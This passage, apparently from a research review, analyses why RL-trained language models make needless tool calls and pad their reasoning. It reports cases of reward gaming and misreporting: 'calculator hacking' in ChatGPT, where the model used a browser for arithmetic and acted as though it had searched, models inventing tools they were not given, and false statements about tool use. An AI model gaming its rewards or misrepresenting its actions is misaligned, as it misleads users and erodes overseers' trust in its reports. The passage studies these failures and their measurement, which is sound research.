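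In one case, a model needed to rotate a picture by 90 degrees and did so on its first try. It then made further, unnecessary changes to the orientation, which spoiled the picture, and it failed the task. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model maximising the step reward. But under their published rule, the later calls earned nothing in that attempt, because the model had already received the bonus for the required rotation. The model may have been repeating a routine that had earned rewards on other pictures, which would make this a step-level habit.

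The model's failure to get the answer isn't enough to show that it had a drive to use tools. Training had rewarded using the required tools as much as getting the answer right, so a model that risked the answer to make sure it used them was acting in line with the rewards its developers had set. A single example can't settle which explanation is right.

Guo and colleagues added three penalties of 0.5 each to stop this behaviour. The model incurs a penalty when it takes more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, when it rotates or flips a picture that needs no tool, and when it bases a correct answer on a crop that almost entirely misses the relevant area.

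They then retrained a seven-billion-parameter model twice, once without the penalties and once without the step bonuses. On V\*, a test of finding small details, the full design scored 83.7. The model without bonuses scored 78.5, and the one without penalties scored 71.2, below its score of 74.6 before any training. On a test that required several tools in sequence, the full design again scored highest, at 60.1, but the model without penalties scored 55.9, ahead of the model without bonuses at 50.7. The bonuses taught a useful skill, and excess tool use did the most damage where the task required fewer tools.

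The design also included rewards for using extra tools, meaning tools that were not on the list. One measured whether an extra tool helped by comparing eight rollouts on the same problem. If the rollouts without an extra tool almost always failed and the rollouts with one did better, each successful rollout that used an extra tool earned a reward equal to the difference in accuracy. Another reward was a flat bonus for any correct answer that used at least one extra tool, whether or not the tool had contributed.

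As training went on, the model earned more reward from successful use of extra tools. The flat bonus would have produced this trend even if the tools were useless, though Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that the model was discovering helpful ones. The extra tools included sharpening and raising contrast, which can plausibly make text easier to read, but also blurring and darkening.

### Paying for coverage of a list

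Many tasks need several tool calls in the right order, and a common approach is to reward the model for recall, the share of reference calls it makes. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesize and Reward* that this reward is flawed because it ignores everything else the model does. An extra call might match a reference call and raise the score, but it can't lower it.

Their solution, developed at IBM, is a penalty that starts only after the model exceeds a budget:

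penalty = 0.5 × (calls − budget) ÷ budget

The budget is 1.5 times the number of reference calls, rounded up, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six. A model that makes nine calls is three over, so its penalty is 0.25. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, which reduces it to 0.0375.

This penalty is small. In the same task, covering one more reference step adds 0.125 to the total reward, while each call over the budget subtracts 0.0125. Counting only these two amounts, an extra call raises the expected reward if it has better than a one-in-ten chance of completing a missing step. The reward also discourages careless guessing by including the average validity of all calls, which a failed call can lower, and the share of calls that use a tool on the reference list. Training also included 1,122 requests that needed no tool, on which the model received 1 point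 for making no calls and 0 otherwise.

The light charge worked better than a strict one. Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a four-billion-parameter model with different versions of the reward and tested it on three benchmarks:

| Reward | Berkeley multi-turn test | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty for every call beyond the reference number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

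On the first two tests, which involve multi-turn conversations, penalising every extra call was worse than no penalty. A reference list records one way of doing a task, but some calls outside it are reasonable, such as looking up an account before changing it, so penalising them all teaches the model to skip useful checks.

These scores measure task success and don't show how many more calls the model made without the penalty, so the argument that coverage rewards cause excess calls rests mainly on the formula. The formula does create an incentive for excess calls, but the results of Qian and colleagues illustrate that a model doesn't always learn to exploit such incentives.

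### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

These examples come from research models, most of them small, but calculator hacking, the disguised use of a browser for arithmetic, occurred in a very widely used product. Neither OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) nor the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues identifies the reward behind it. The case fits the pattern of an exploited step reward, but it doesn't confirm that a reward for browsing caused the behavior.

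Williams and colleagues measured the behaviour in a study of deployment simulation, a method that uses real conversations to test models. Ordinary safety tests use prompts written or selected to be difficult, so they reveal little about how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. Models can also recognise many of these prompts as tests.

The researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model grades the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and for misalignment categories such as calculator hacking, it also reads the new model's private reasoning. The share of replies it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade its real conversations the same way and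 compare the two rates.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

The forecasts were often good. OpenAI reports that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across the models in the study. The researchers also established, after GPT-5.1 came out, that an automated search for new problems in the simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release.

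Of the 20 categories the researchers forecast for GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was the one they got most wrong. They fixed their forecast after the model's release but before looking at the results. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had expected a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the behaviour became about three times as common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March with results from an earlier run of the simulation, had called very significant increases in misaligned behaviour unlikely.

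To find the source of the error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real conversations between users and that model. This should have removed the error if a change in what users were asking had caused it. Most of the error remained, so the main problem was in the simulated environment. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since corrected this.

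Tools make realism particularly difficult because their results depend on websites and files that keep changing. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network services. This made the imitation good enough that a model asked to pick out the real rollout did no better than chance.

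The miss also shows that the same model, replying in the same kind of conversation, did far less calculator hacking in a slightly different technical setting. The habit might be tied to particular features of the ChatGPT environment, or the simulated browser might not have worked quite like the real one and given the model fewer opportunities.

The behaviour was much rarer in GPT-5.4 than fabricated facts (322.3 per 100,000 replies) or false statements about tools (206.8). But these rates cover all replies, the great majority of which presumably required no arithmetic. The rate must have been higher among replies that did, but the study doesn't report it.

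Rates this low are also sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, that would add 10 cases per 100,000, nearly all of GPT-5.2's rate. Such errors would not easily explain the rise to 35.2, since the same grader assessed both models. Changes in ChatGPT's instructions or traffic might explain part of the rise. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next.

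OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was the highest for any misaligned behaviour in the study, which implies a rate above 322 per 100,000. The rate then fell by a factor of at least 29 in GPT-5.2 before tripling in GPT-5.4. While calculator hacking tripled between those last two models, requests for needless confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000.

After the first drop, whatever its cause, the behaviour persisted in two later models among users whose conversations mostly did not look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge real ChatGPT conversations, it classified only 5.4% of them as evaluations. A model that exploited a reward only when it thought it was in training should have largely stopped in such conversations, so the persistence somewhat favours a habit. However, a model can recognise an ordinary conversation without having any evidence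 that browsing no longer earns reward.

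## Why do models overuse tools when only the final answer is rewarded?

OpenAI has not identified the reward behind calculator hacking, so a bonus for browsing is only one possible cause. Another is that training rewarded the final answer and did not penalize tool calls. Under those conditions, any call that might improve the answer raises the model's expected reward, and a useless call doesn't lower it. This could produce much of the same behaviour without any reward for intermediate steps.

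### When a call pays

Zeng and colleagues treat the decision to use a tool as a comparison of two expected rewards. Let R be the reward for a correct answer and c the reward that a call costs. Let p(tool) and p(alone) be the probabilities of answering correctly with and without the tool. Answering alone earns p(alone) × R on average, and calling the tool earns p(tool) × R − c. The call therefore pays when

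[p(tool) − p(alone)] × R > c

If R is 1 and each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward, a call raises the expected reward only if it increases the probability of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. If there is no penalty for calls, any increase is enough, even one extra correct answer in 10,000 attempts.

A step reward of b points per call changes the condition to

[p(tool) − p(alone)] × R > c − b

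If tool calls carry no penalty and each earns a bonus of 0.01, a call raises the expected reward even if it lowers the probability of a correct answer by almost one percentage point. The two explanations therefore differ over calls that don't help, which raise the expected reward only when calls earn a bonus.

If a tool helps on most training questions, a model can learn to use it on the rest too, even when it isn't needed. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that needless calls carry no penalty as long as the final answer stays correct.

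### How often models make needless calls

Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models on mathematics problems, with and without a Python interpreter. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the interpreter. A problem counted as simple for that model if at least half of these attempts were right, and as complex otherwise. The models then tried the problems again and could choose whether to use the interpreter. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. The middle group contains research models trained by reinforcement learning to run code.

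| Model | Calls per simple problem | Accuracy on simple problems, no tool | Accuracy on simple problems, with tool | Calls per complex problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.88 |
| *Average of six frontier models* | 0.53 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 0.58 |
| ZeroTIR-7B | 0.21 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 0.29 |
| ReTool-7B | 1.19 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 1.25 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 89.9 | 96.9 | 1.83 |
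| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 98.1 | 91.8 | 2.90 |
| *Average of four RL-trained models* | 1.42 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.47 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.58 |
| *Average of six open models* | 0.86 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 0.93 |

Models called the tool almost as often on problems they could already solve as on problems they couldn't. The RL-trained models made 65% more calls on simple problems than the open models, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign that RL training worsens overuse. But ReTool-32B accounts for nearly all of the difference. The other three RL-trained models average 0.87 calls, about the same as the open models. The groups also differ in their base models, and each model has its own set of simple problems.

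Some results suggest measurement faults. On 959 of the 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts without tools, which is hard to believe of a capable model.

Tool calls can't explain all of the lost accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points while making one call per ten problems, so calls would have had to spoil its answers on more than four in ten of the problems where it used a tool. Part of the drop may come from how the problems were selected. Each model's simple set includes some problems that it solved by luck the first time, and its accuracy on those would probably fall on a second try even without a tool. Any loss that the calls did cause would suggest something stronger than the lack of a penalty for calling, since an outcome reward doesn't favor calls that make the answer worse.

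A tool can also hurt a model's performance just by being available. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from memory, with and without a related but unnecessary tool. The tool's presence cut the share of questions answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Lower accuracy when a tool is available is therefore poor evidence that a model gave up the right answer to make a call.

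### What happened during training

To test whether outcome rewards cause the excess, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate worked examples that used the interpreter, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to mathematics problems. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem during reinforcement learning. The trained models also made more calls than the most a correct answer should need, which the researchers had estimated from 1,024 attempts per problem.

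They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct answer, so a correct answer after three calls received 0.85 instead of 1. Wrong answers still received −1. The table compares the starting models, the models trained on the outcome reward and the models trained with the penalty.

| Model and training | GSM8K: accuracy | Calls | AIME 2024: accuracy | Calls | AIME 2025: accuracy | Calls |
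|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 60.7 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 7B, outcome reward | 92.3 | 2.2 | 40.0 | 4.5 | 23.3 | 8.6 |
| 7B, with charge | 92.4 | 0.3 | 35.8 | 2.3 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| 32B, before training | 91.4 | 1.0 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| 32B, outcome reward | 94.1 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 3.2 | 54.7 | 4.1 |
| 32B, with charge | 94.9 | 0.1 | 59.2 | 1.5 | 53.3 | 1.7 |

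On average across the three tests, the penalty on tool calls cut the smaller model's calls by two thirds, from 5.1 to 1.7, and its accuracy by about one percentage point. The larger model made about 60% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. Most of the calls had evidently been unnecessary. On the grade-school problems, the smaller model dropped nearly all of its calls and lost no accuracy.

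A penalty can reduce tool calls regardless of what caused them, so better evidence that rewarding only the final answer increases calls is that they rose in a run with no reward for calling. The effect varied with model size and problem difficulty. On easy problems, the outcome reward led the smaller model to make more calls, but the larger model made half as many as before. Some of the increase on competition problems was presumably useful, since accuracy on them rose steeply.

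The label "outcome reward" also needs checking case by case. Zeng and colleagues followed *ReTool* (2025), a method for teaching models to run code while they reason, and describe a plain reward of 1 or −1. PSRL's *ReTool*, a public recipe inspired by that method, gives wrong answers a bonus for tool use, which can raise their reward from −1 to −0.6. A model trained with this recipe might be described as learning from outcomes alone, even though it received a step reward.

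### Misjudged knowledge

Zeng and colleagues propose, as a second cause, that models underestimate what they can do unaided. Under the rule above, a model will overrate the gain from calling a tool if it puts p(alone) too low or trusts tools too much.

To measure what the models could do without tools, the researchers had them answer each problem 1,024 times. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it almost never solved alone. The lack of a penalty for calls doesn't explain the second result, because a model that calls a tool whenever it might help should do so most on the problems it is worst at solving alone.

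The researchers then trained models on pairs of responses to the same problem, teaching them to prefer a correct answer with few tool calls to a response with many. In ReTool-32B, calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by about three points. In Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 22.7% and accuracy rose by about one point. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as correcting the models' estimates of what they know. But the pairs directly taught the models to make fewer calls, which could work without changing those estimates.

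Models' internal activations often appear to contain information about whether a tool is needed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six open models on tasks ranging from adding small numbers to looking up invented facts. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, recorded before the model wrote anything, to predict whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. It also worked well among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

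When Sun and colleagues used the classifier's prediction to write the opening of each reply, such as a sentence stating that the model could solve the task directly, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. This weakens the idea that the models call tools because they can't tell when they need one. It doesn't show that they knew in any fuller sense, because a classifier can extract information that the model doesn't use. A habit of calling any available tool fits better. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing, and telling them to use tools sparingly also removed calls that they needed.

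### Search agents

Web search shows more clearly how a generally useful tool becomes a default. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward only for the final answer. By the 50th training step, the agent almost never answered without searching. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half.

The model could answer only 12.7% of the questions without searching at training step 100, and 24.3% at step 300. Always searching was therefore close to the best policy, and searching on questions the model could already answer was not penalized. As the model learned more, always searching became less appropriate, but the outcome reward could not correct it.

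Tang and colleagues also compared several ways of training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. For questions the model could answer from memory, the third column gives the share on which it searched anyway.

| Training | Searches per question | Needless searching (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful attempts | 1.56 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
| Search-R1, outcome reward | 1.25 | 82.8 | 42.9 |
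| GRPO, outcome reward | 2.94 | 100.0 | 50.2 |
| StepSearch, step rewards | 1.69 | 99.9 | 47.6 |
| HiPRAG, step rewards | 2.19 | 100.0 | 49.8 |

The agent that searched most had no step reward. The comparison shows that an outcome reward alone can lead an agent to search needlessly on every question where that is possible. It does not fairly test a bonus for searching, because StepSearch and HiPRAG were partly meant to prevent redundant searches. Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also attribute needless searching to rewards that put correctness first. They reduced searches by 39.6% at similar accuracy by penalizing extra searches only when the answer was right.

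Larger commercial models also search too much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gradually raised the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make. Its accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, while its costs kept growing. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On questions with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, it lowered the rate of correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. The rewards behind most of these models are not public, so the study can show how common the problem is but not its cause.

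### Where free calls stay rare

The lack of a penalty on tool calls isn't enough to cause overuse, since in work on images and computer interfaces, models trained without one often don't overuse tools. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on the same data and prompts. A model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question, while a model first trained with tool rewards made three to five, even though its second stage of training no longer rewarded calls.

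The visual agents in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) rarely used tools by the end of training unless they received a bonus. The bonus raised tool use sharply but accuracy only modestly. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a bonus for agents that operate a computer raised their rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, but their accuracy on new tasks did not change.

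This contrast arises from how much a call improves the final answer. Search and code greatly improve answers to hard factual and mathematical questions, so an outcome reward favours calling them, and the tendency spreads to easy questions. When a tool adds little, an outcome reward gives a model almost nothing to learn from, and calls become common only if something else rewards them. Step rewards therefore do cause extra calls, but their effect is easiest to detect when the tool is of little use.

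### Invented tools

Tool behaviour can change even when training involves no tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions they could answer only with a particular tool, such as one that gives the current time in a named village. The models received either no tool or an irrelevant one. A model failed if it invented a tool or used the irrelevant one instead of admitting that it couldn't answer.

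Qwen2.5-7B failed on 34.8% of the questions when it had no tools and on 54.7% when it had an irrelevant one. Both rates rose steadily as the researchers trained it on tool-use tasks, and a finished model of this kind failed on 90.2% with no tools and 100% with an irrelevant one. The rates also rose when the researchers trained the original model on grade-school mathematics without any tools, so a reward for calling tools can't explain that increase.

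Yin and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason encourages it to fill gaps with plausible inventions. Switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, with no further training, raised its failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it was given an irrelevant tool. With no tool, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, an increase of about four questions out of 296.

Inventing a tool call is a different error from making an unnecessary one, because the model needed the tool but pretended to have it. Rewarding correct answers can encourage this pretence if admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong guess. When Yin and colleagues told the tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given, its failure rate without tools fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Ignoring such an instruction is one sign of a drive, but a small, narrowly trained model may just be bad at following instructions.

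### From needless calls to their cause

If a tool often helped during training, we should expect needless calls with or without a step reward, so they are weak evidence that a step reward caused the overuse. If the tool rarely helped, a step reward is the more likely cause.

The case for a drive is weaker still when tool calls carry no penalty, because the model gives up nothing to make them. An outcome reward could have taught ChatGPT to use its browser for arithmetic because browsing was available and sometimes helped. It less easily explains why the model acted as though it had run a search. A grader that favoured answers that looked researched may have rewarded that pretence, but then the model would be exploiting the reward, not showing a drive to browse.

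## Why do reasoning models grow longer and recheck finished answers?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. When the reward depends only on the answer, the model isn't penalized for writing more, just as it isn't penalized for making extra tool calls. The working often gets longer during training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to write hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, which DeepSeek linked to the model's growing ability to solve hard problems.

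Some of the added text is useful, and the rest is length inflation, meaning growth beyond what the task needs. One form is redundant verification, in which the model keeps checking a correct answer without changing it.

### Measuring the waste

Researchers can test whether long reasoning is useful by limiting its length. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that accuracy on hard mathematics tests rises steadily with the length a model is allowed. A tighter limit therefore often removes useful work.

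Researchers look for the point in a single solution where the correct answer first appears. Wei and colleagues check each sentence with a program that extracts any candidate answer and compares it with the known one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupt the model after every step and make it answer immediately. Interrupting the model can place this point earlier than checking sentences does, because a model may be able to guess an answer it has not yet worked out.

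Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, use a score called outcome efficiency, which is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the total number of tokens in the solution. A 1,000-token solution that first reaches the correct answer at token 880 scores 0.88.

Researchers also measure the share of checks that find an error. A low share suggests that the model checks too much, but it may also mean that the checks miss errors.

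### Checks that find nothing

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied four open-weight models on four sets of math problems, using GPT-5 to label each step of the solutions. In many cases, about a third or more of the steps were reflective, meaning that the model commented on its own reasoning. Some of these steps changed the approach, while others rechecked an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed that result.

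All four models had the highest proportion of reflective steps on MATH500, which is easier than the study's AIME competition problems. If models checked because they were unsure, we would expect a higher proportion on the harder problems. But a short solution to an easy problem could have a higher proportion of reflective steps while containing fewer of them.

Long and colleagues then built a system to interrupt useless checks. It records the model's past checks and whether they found errors. When the model starts a new check, the system looks up similar past ones. If those rarely found errors, it inserts a short text prompting the model to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

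Zhang and colleagues tested models on problems about networks of up to 160 nodes, such as finding the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another. They looked most closely at the solutions of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Checks made up a substantial part of its reasoning, and usually fewer than 30% of them found an error.

However, its outcome efficiency was above 0.88 on every type of network problem, so on average less than 12% of the text came after the correct answer. Most of the checking happened in the middle of the solution, so it was not redundant verification in the strict sense. These problems are also hard enough that some of the unsuccessful checks probably missed real errors.

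Counting how often a model checks its work requires the full text of its reasoning. Developers of the leading commercial models usually show only a summary, and there seem to be no comparable published counts for current frontier models.

### Credit for text after the answer

Wei and colleagues tracked checking while training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. As its accuracy rose, it used words associated with checking more often, both before and after its first correct answer. The earlier checks may have helped the model find the answer, but the later ones could at best leave a correct answer unchanged.

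Successful rollouts rechecked their answers slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, so training reinforced checking even though no part of the reward was for it.

Checking may be more common in successful rollouts because it catches some errors. Training then reinforces it in every successful rollout where it appears, including those where it didn't help. Successful rollouts may also settle on an answer sooner and have more room to repeat it, in which case training reinforces the repetition even though it didn't contribute to the success.

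To break this link, Wei and colleagues edited the rollouts during training. Their method finds a point at or after the first correct answer where the model would answer correctly if asked for its final answer. It deletes the reasoning after that point and has the model write its reply from there. If the reply is correct, the edited rollout joins the group with a score of 1. Correct original rollouts score 0 and wrong ones score −1, so training favors stopping there over continuing to reason.

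The lower score for the original could also discourage the reasoning that found the answer, since both versions begin with it. The method avoids this by leaving the shared beginning of the original out of the update. The method produced an acceptable edit for 87% of rollouts.

The researchers tested the method on three other Qwen3 models that could already reason at length. The table gives averages over three mathematics tests, a science test and a coding test.

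| Model | Thinking tokens: original | GRPO | Editing | Accuracy: original | GRPO | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 79.8 |

Editing shortened the models' thinking by 22% to 28% and lowered accuracy by at most one point. On a sample of competition problems, most of the reduction was in text after the first correct answer, so a lot of that text was unnecessary.

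As with penalties on tool calls, the fact that the fix works is weak evidence about what caused the behavior. Ordinary GRPO made all three models' outputs slightly shorter, even though it gave the text after the answer full credit. Shared credit can therefore let checking grow, but does not always. These models already checked a lot, and extra checks may no longer have been more common in their successful rollouts than in failed ones.

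### A discount on long wrong answers

Standard GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length. Liu and colleagues showed that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.

Suppose two of four rollouts are wrong, so each wrong one has an advantage of −1. One is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The update discourages the short answer's tokens ten times as strongly, so training favours longer answers when the model is wrong. If the two correct answers have these same lengths, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in the short one and 0.001 in the long one, so training favours shorter answers when the model is right.

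Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which leaves out this division by length. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Because Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older algorithm whose formula does not include it.

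*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this account with a related training method. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one trained only on right answers. But the effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), on a sample of 100 grade-school problems, 100 steps of GRPO increased the average length of wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct answers at about 212.

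Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the bias matters little in GRPO because right and wrong answers push length in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Its limits discard more of the wrong answers, so the preference for short correct answers dominates. In one experiment, responses grew under GRPO but shrank under GSPO. When the researchers cancelled the division in GSPO, responses grew faster.

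The division can thus lengthen wrong answers, but it doesn't directly explain redundant verification, because it favours correct answers that stop early.

### From hard problems to easy ones

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that responses grew longer even on problems that a model already solved in every attempt when training began, including test problems that were not part of the training. Neither shared credit nor the length division can explain this growth directly, because the advantages on such problems are zero, so the model learns nothing about length from them.

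Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, but increased more on hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems, where hesitation and checking help, makes the model more likely to use these words on all problems. Each use tends to start another stretch of reasoning. The researchers observed the words and the reasoning length increasing together, which does not prove that the words caused the growth.

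This is consistent with a step-level habit, in which the model checks an easy answer because the problem resembles harder ones where checking helped. This explanation also fits a result from Liu, Yin and colleagues. When they trained a model with GSPO on a general set of science and mathematics questions, its responses got shorter, but when they added a set that required more complex reasoning, its responses got longer.

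Responses can grow longer without reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model by imitation instead, its responses to easy problems also grew. Imitating long solutions can evidently teach a model to write long solutions even when a short one would do.

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote "wait" and proposed to verify its work before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made this behaviour more frequent in R1-Zero, but responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

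### Rewards for length

Some rewards depend explicitly on length, such as the bonus for longer reasoning that Qian and colleagues tested on tool-using models. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a bonus meant to keep responses varied by rewarding correct answers whose length differs from the group's average. Average length rose to between 1,500 and 2,500 with the bonus and fell to about 1,000 without it.

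Length can also grow when the reward doesn't explicitly include it. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded answers to professional questions in law and finance. With every grader, average length rose from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of responses. The graders may have favoured answers that covered more ground, but the study did not test this. The training also lacked an effective penalty for drifting from the original model.

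A comparison within one task gives better evidence that the choice of reward matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about sound. Responses shrank to almost nothing under GRPO with a reward for the outcome only, but under the study's own reward, which also scored responses against a list of criteria, they grew without limit unless the researchers added a length penalty.

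*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that the median response length fell when two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, were trained with outcome rewards. Whether an outcome reward lengthens the reasoning probably depends on how much the model wrote before training and whether longer attempts succeed more often on the training problems.

### When more reasoning spoils the answer

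Redundant verification wastes tokens but doesn't change the answer. Caldarella and colleagues also measured "harmful overthinking", in which a model reaches the correct answer, keeps reasoning, and ends with a wrong one. The table shows their results for two language models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the 2025 AIME. A step is roughly a line of text.

| Model and test | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, stopped at first correct answer | Steps, full reasoning | Steps, stopped at first correct answer |
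|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8 | 77.9 | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3 | 91.7 | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4 | 84.7 | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME | 38.9 | 72.2 | 514.2 | 144.9 |

On the AIME, each model reached and then lost the correct answer in a third of cases. Models may sometimes reach correct answers by luck. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that wavers between the options will sometimes pick the right one without having solved the problem. Luck explains less on the AIME, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking more often on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what lucky guessing would produce.

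Stopping at the first correct answer requires knowing the answer in advance. A practical rule is to stop once the model's answer has stayed the same for several steps. When the researchers applied a two-step version of this rule to models that reason about images, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1. But accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the rate of spoiled answers rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. The removed reasoning had corrected more answers than it had spoiled.

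Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, trained models to tell the two apart. They split each rollout at the points where the model commits to an answer. Each stretch gets positive credit if it ends in a correct answer and negative credit if it ends in a wrong one. Repeated confirmations of the same correct answer get less credit each time, because rewarding them all equally would encourage overthinking.

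With this method added to Dr. GRPO, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% on four mathematics tests, compared with 58.1% for Dr. GRPO alone and 57.0% for GRPO. GRPO with a simple bonus for short correct solutions averaged 56.9%. Correct solutions from the model trained with this method also contained about twice as many cases of noticing and resolving a contradiction as those from the GRPO model. The accuracy gain is modest, but it came with more self-correction, so reflection is not wasteful in itself.

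### When rechecking is a sensible bet

A defender of the models could reply that rechecking is rational if a model can't tell whether it is right and tokens cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the current answer is correct. Let "fix" be the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer, and "spoil" the chance that it ruins a correct one. A check raises expected accuracy when

(1 − p) × fix > p × spoil

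Suppose a model's answers are correct 90% of the time, and a check fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of correct ones. The check raises accuracy by 1.1 percentage points (2 gained, 0.9 lost), so it is worth making even though it corrects an error only once in 50 attempts. The low success rates that Long and colleagues measured therefore don't show that checking is irrational. If the answers are correct 99% of the time, however, the same check lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points.

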